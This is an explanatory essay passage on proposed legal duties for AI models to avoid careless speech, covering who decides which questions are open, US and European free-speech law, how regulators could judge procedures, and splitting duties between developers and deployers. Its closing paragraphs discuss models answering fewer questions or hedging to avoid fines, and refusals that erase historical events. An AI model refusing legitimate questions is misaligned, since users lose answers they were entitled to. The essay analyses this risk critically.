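Many people will distrust any law that seems to let officials decide what is true. Wachter and colleagues reply that no single body, public or private, should have that power, and that their duty concerns how claims are supported and debated. This works for questions that historians openly dispute, because the assistant can set out the main positions. But someone still has to decide which questions are open. A tobacco company is a stakeholder in the debate about smoking, and in a country with state-controlled media the government might well run the consultation. Evans and colleagues also worried that political interests could capture the bodies that judge truthfulness and use them for censorship and propaganda.

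Public participation is also hard to reconcile with the complaint that models treat truth as majority opinion, because a consultation could simply replace the majority view on the web with the majority view of its participants. Wachter and colleagues would say that consultation is meant to add perspectives, not to take a vote. That aim is sensible for contested history but irrelevant to facts one can look up, such as someone's birthplace.

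Free expression law is a more serious obstacle to such a duty in the United States than in Europe. European law protects incorrect statements but already holds journalists to a standard of good faith, so a duty to follow careful procedures might be lawful there. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a false statement does not lose constitutional protection merely because it is false. An American law that required companies to include particular viewpoints would be even harder to defend in court. Requiring companies to publish their error rates would interfere less with speech.

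Wachter and colleagues accept that observers can reasonably disagree about whether an answer is careless speech, which is a problem if a fine depends on that judgment. A regulator could avoid some of these disputes by judging a company's procedures and its results over thousands of answers, and by starting with defects that are easy to check, such as references that don't exist. It would need a better test before it could judge one-sidedness.

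The duty would be harder for some organisations to meet than for others. A museum that builds a visitor guide on somebody else's model can't retrain it, and may not be able to afford an audit. Wachter and colleagues want the duty to cover specialised tools too, but they note a similar difficulty for platforms that host a model developed elsewhere. Lawmakers could assign each obligation to whoever controls the relevant part. The developer would be responsible for how often the model guesses, and the museum for the documents it supplies. The AI Act sets a precedent for treating companies differently, since it already places extra duties on developers of the largest models.

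A company might also meet its duty by having its model answer fewer questions. A fine for wrong answers would work like the points deducted for them in Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule. The larger the fine, the more certain a model would have to be before answering was worth the risk. If the fine is too large, users lose answers that would have helped them. Search Engine Journal expects the German rulings to make AI search hedge more, or decline to answer, when it is unclear which person a query is about.

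A model should decline to answer if it would otherwise accuse the wrong doctor of a crime, but not when someone asks about a massacre that a government would prefer people to forget. Wachter and colleagues themselves warn that refusals of the second kind can erase events from history. A regulator would therefore have to penalise companies for unnecessary refusals as well as for errors.
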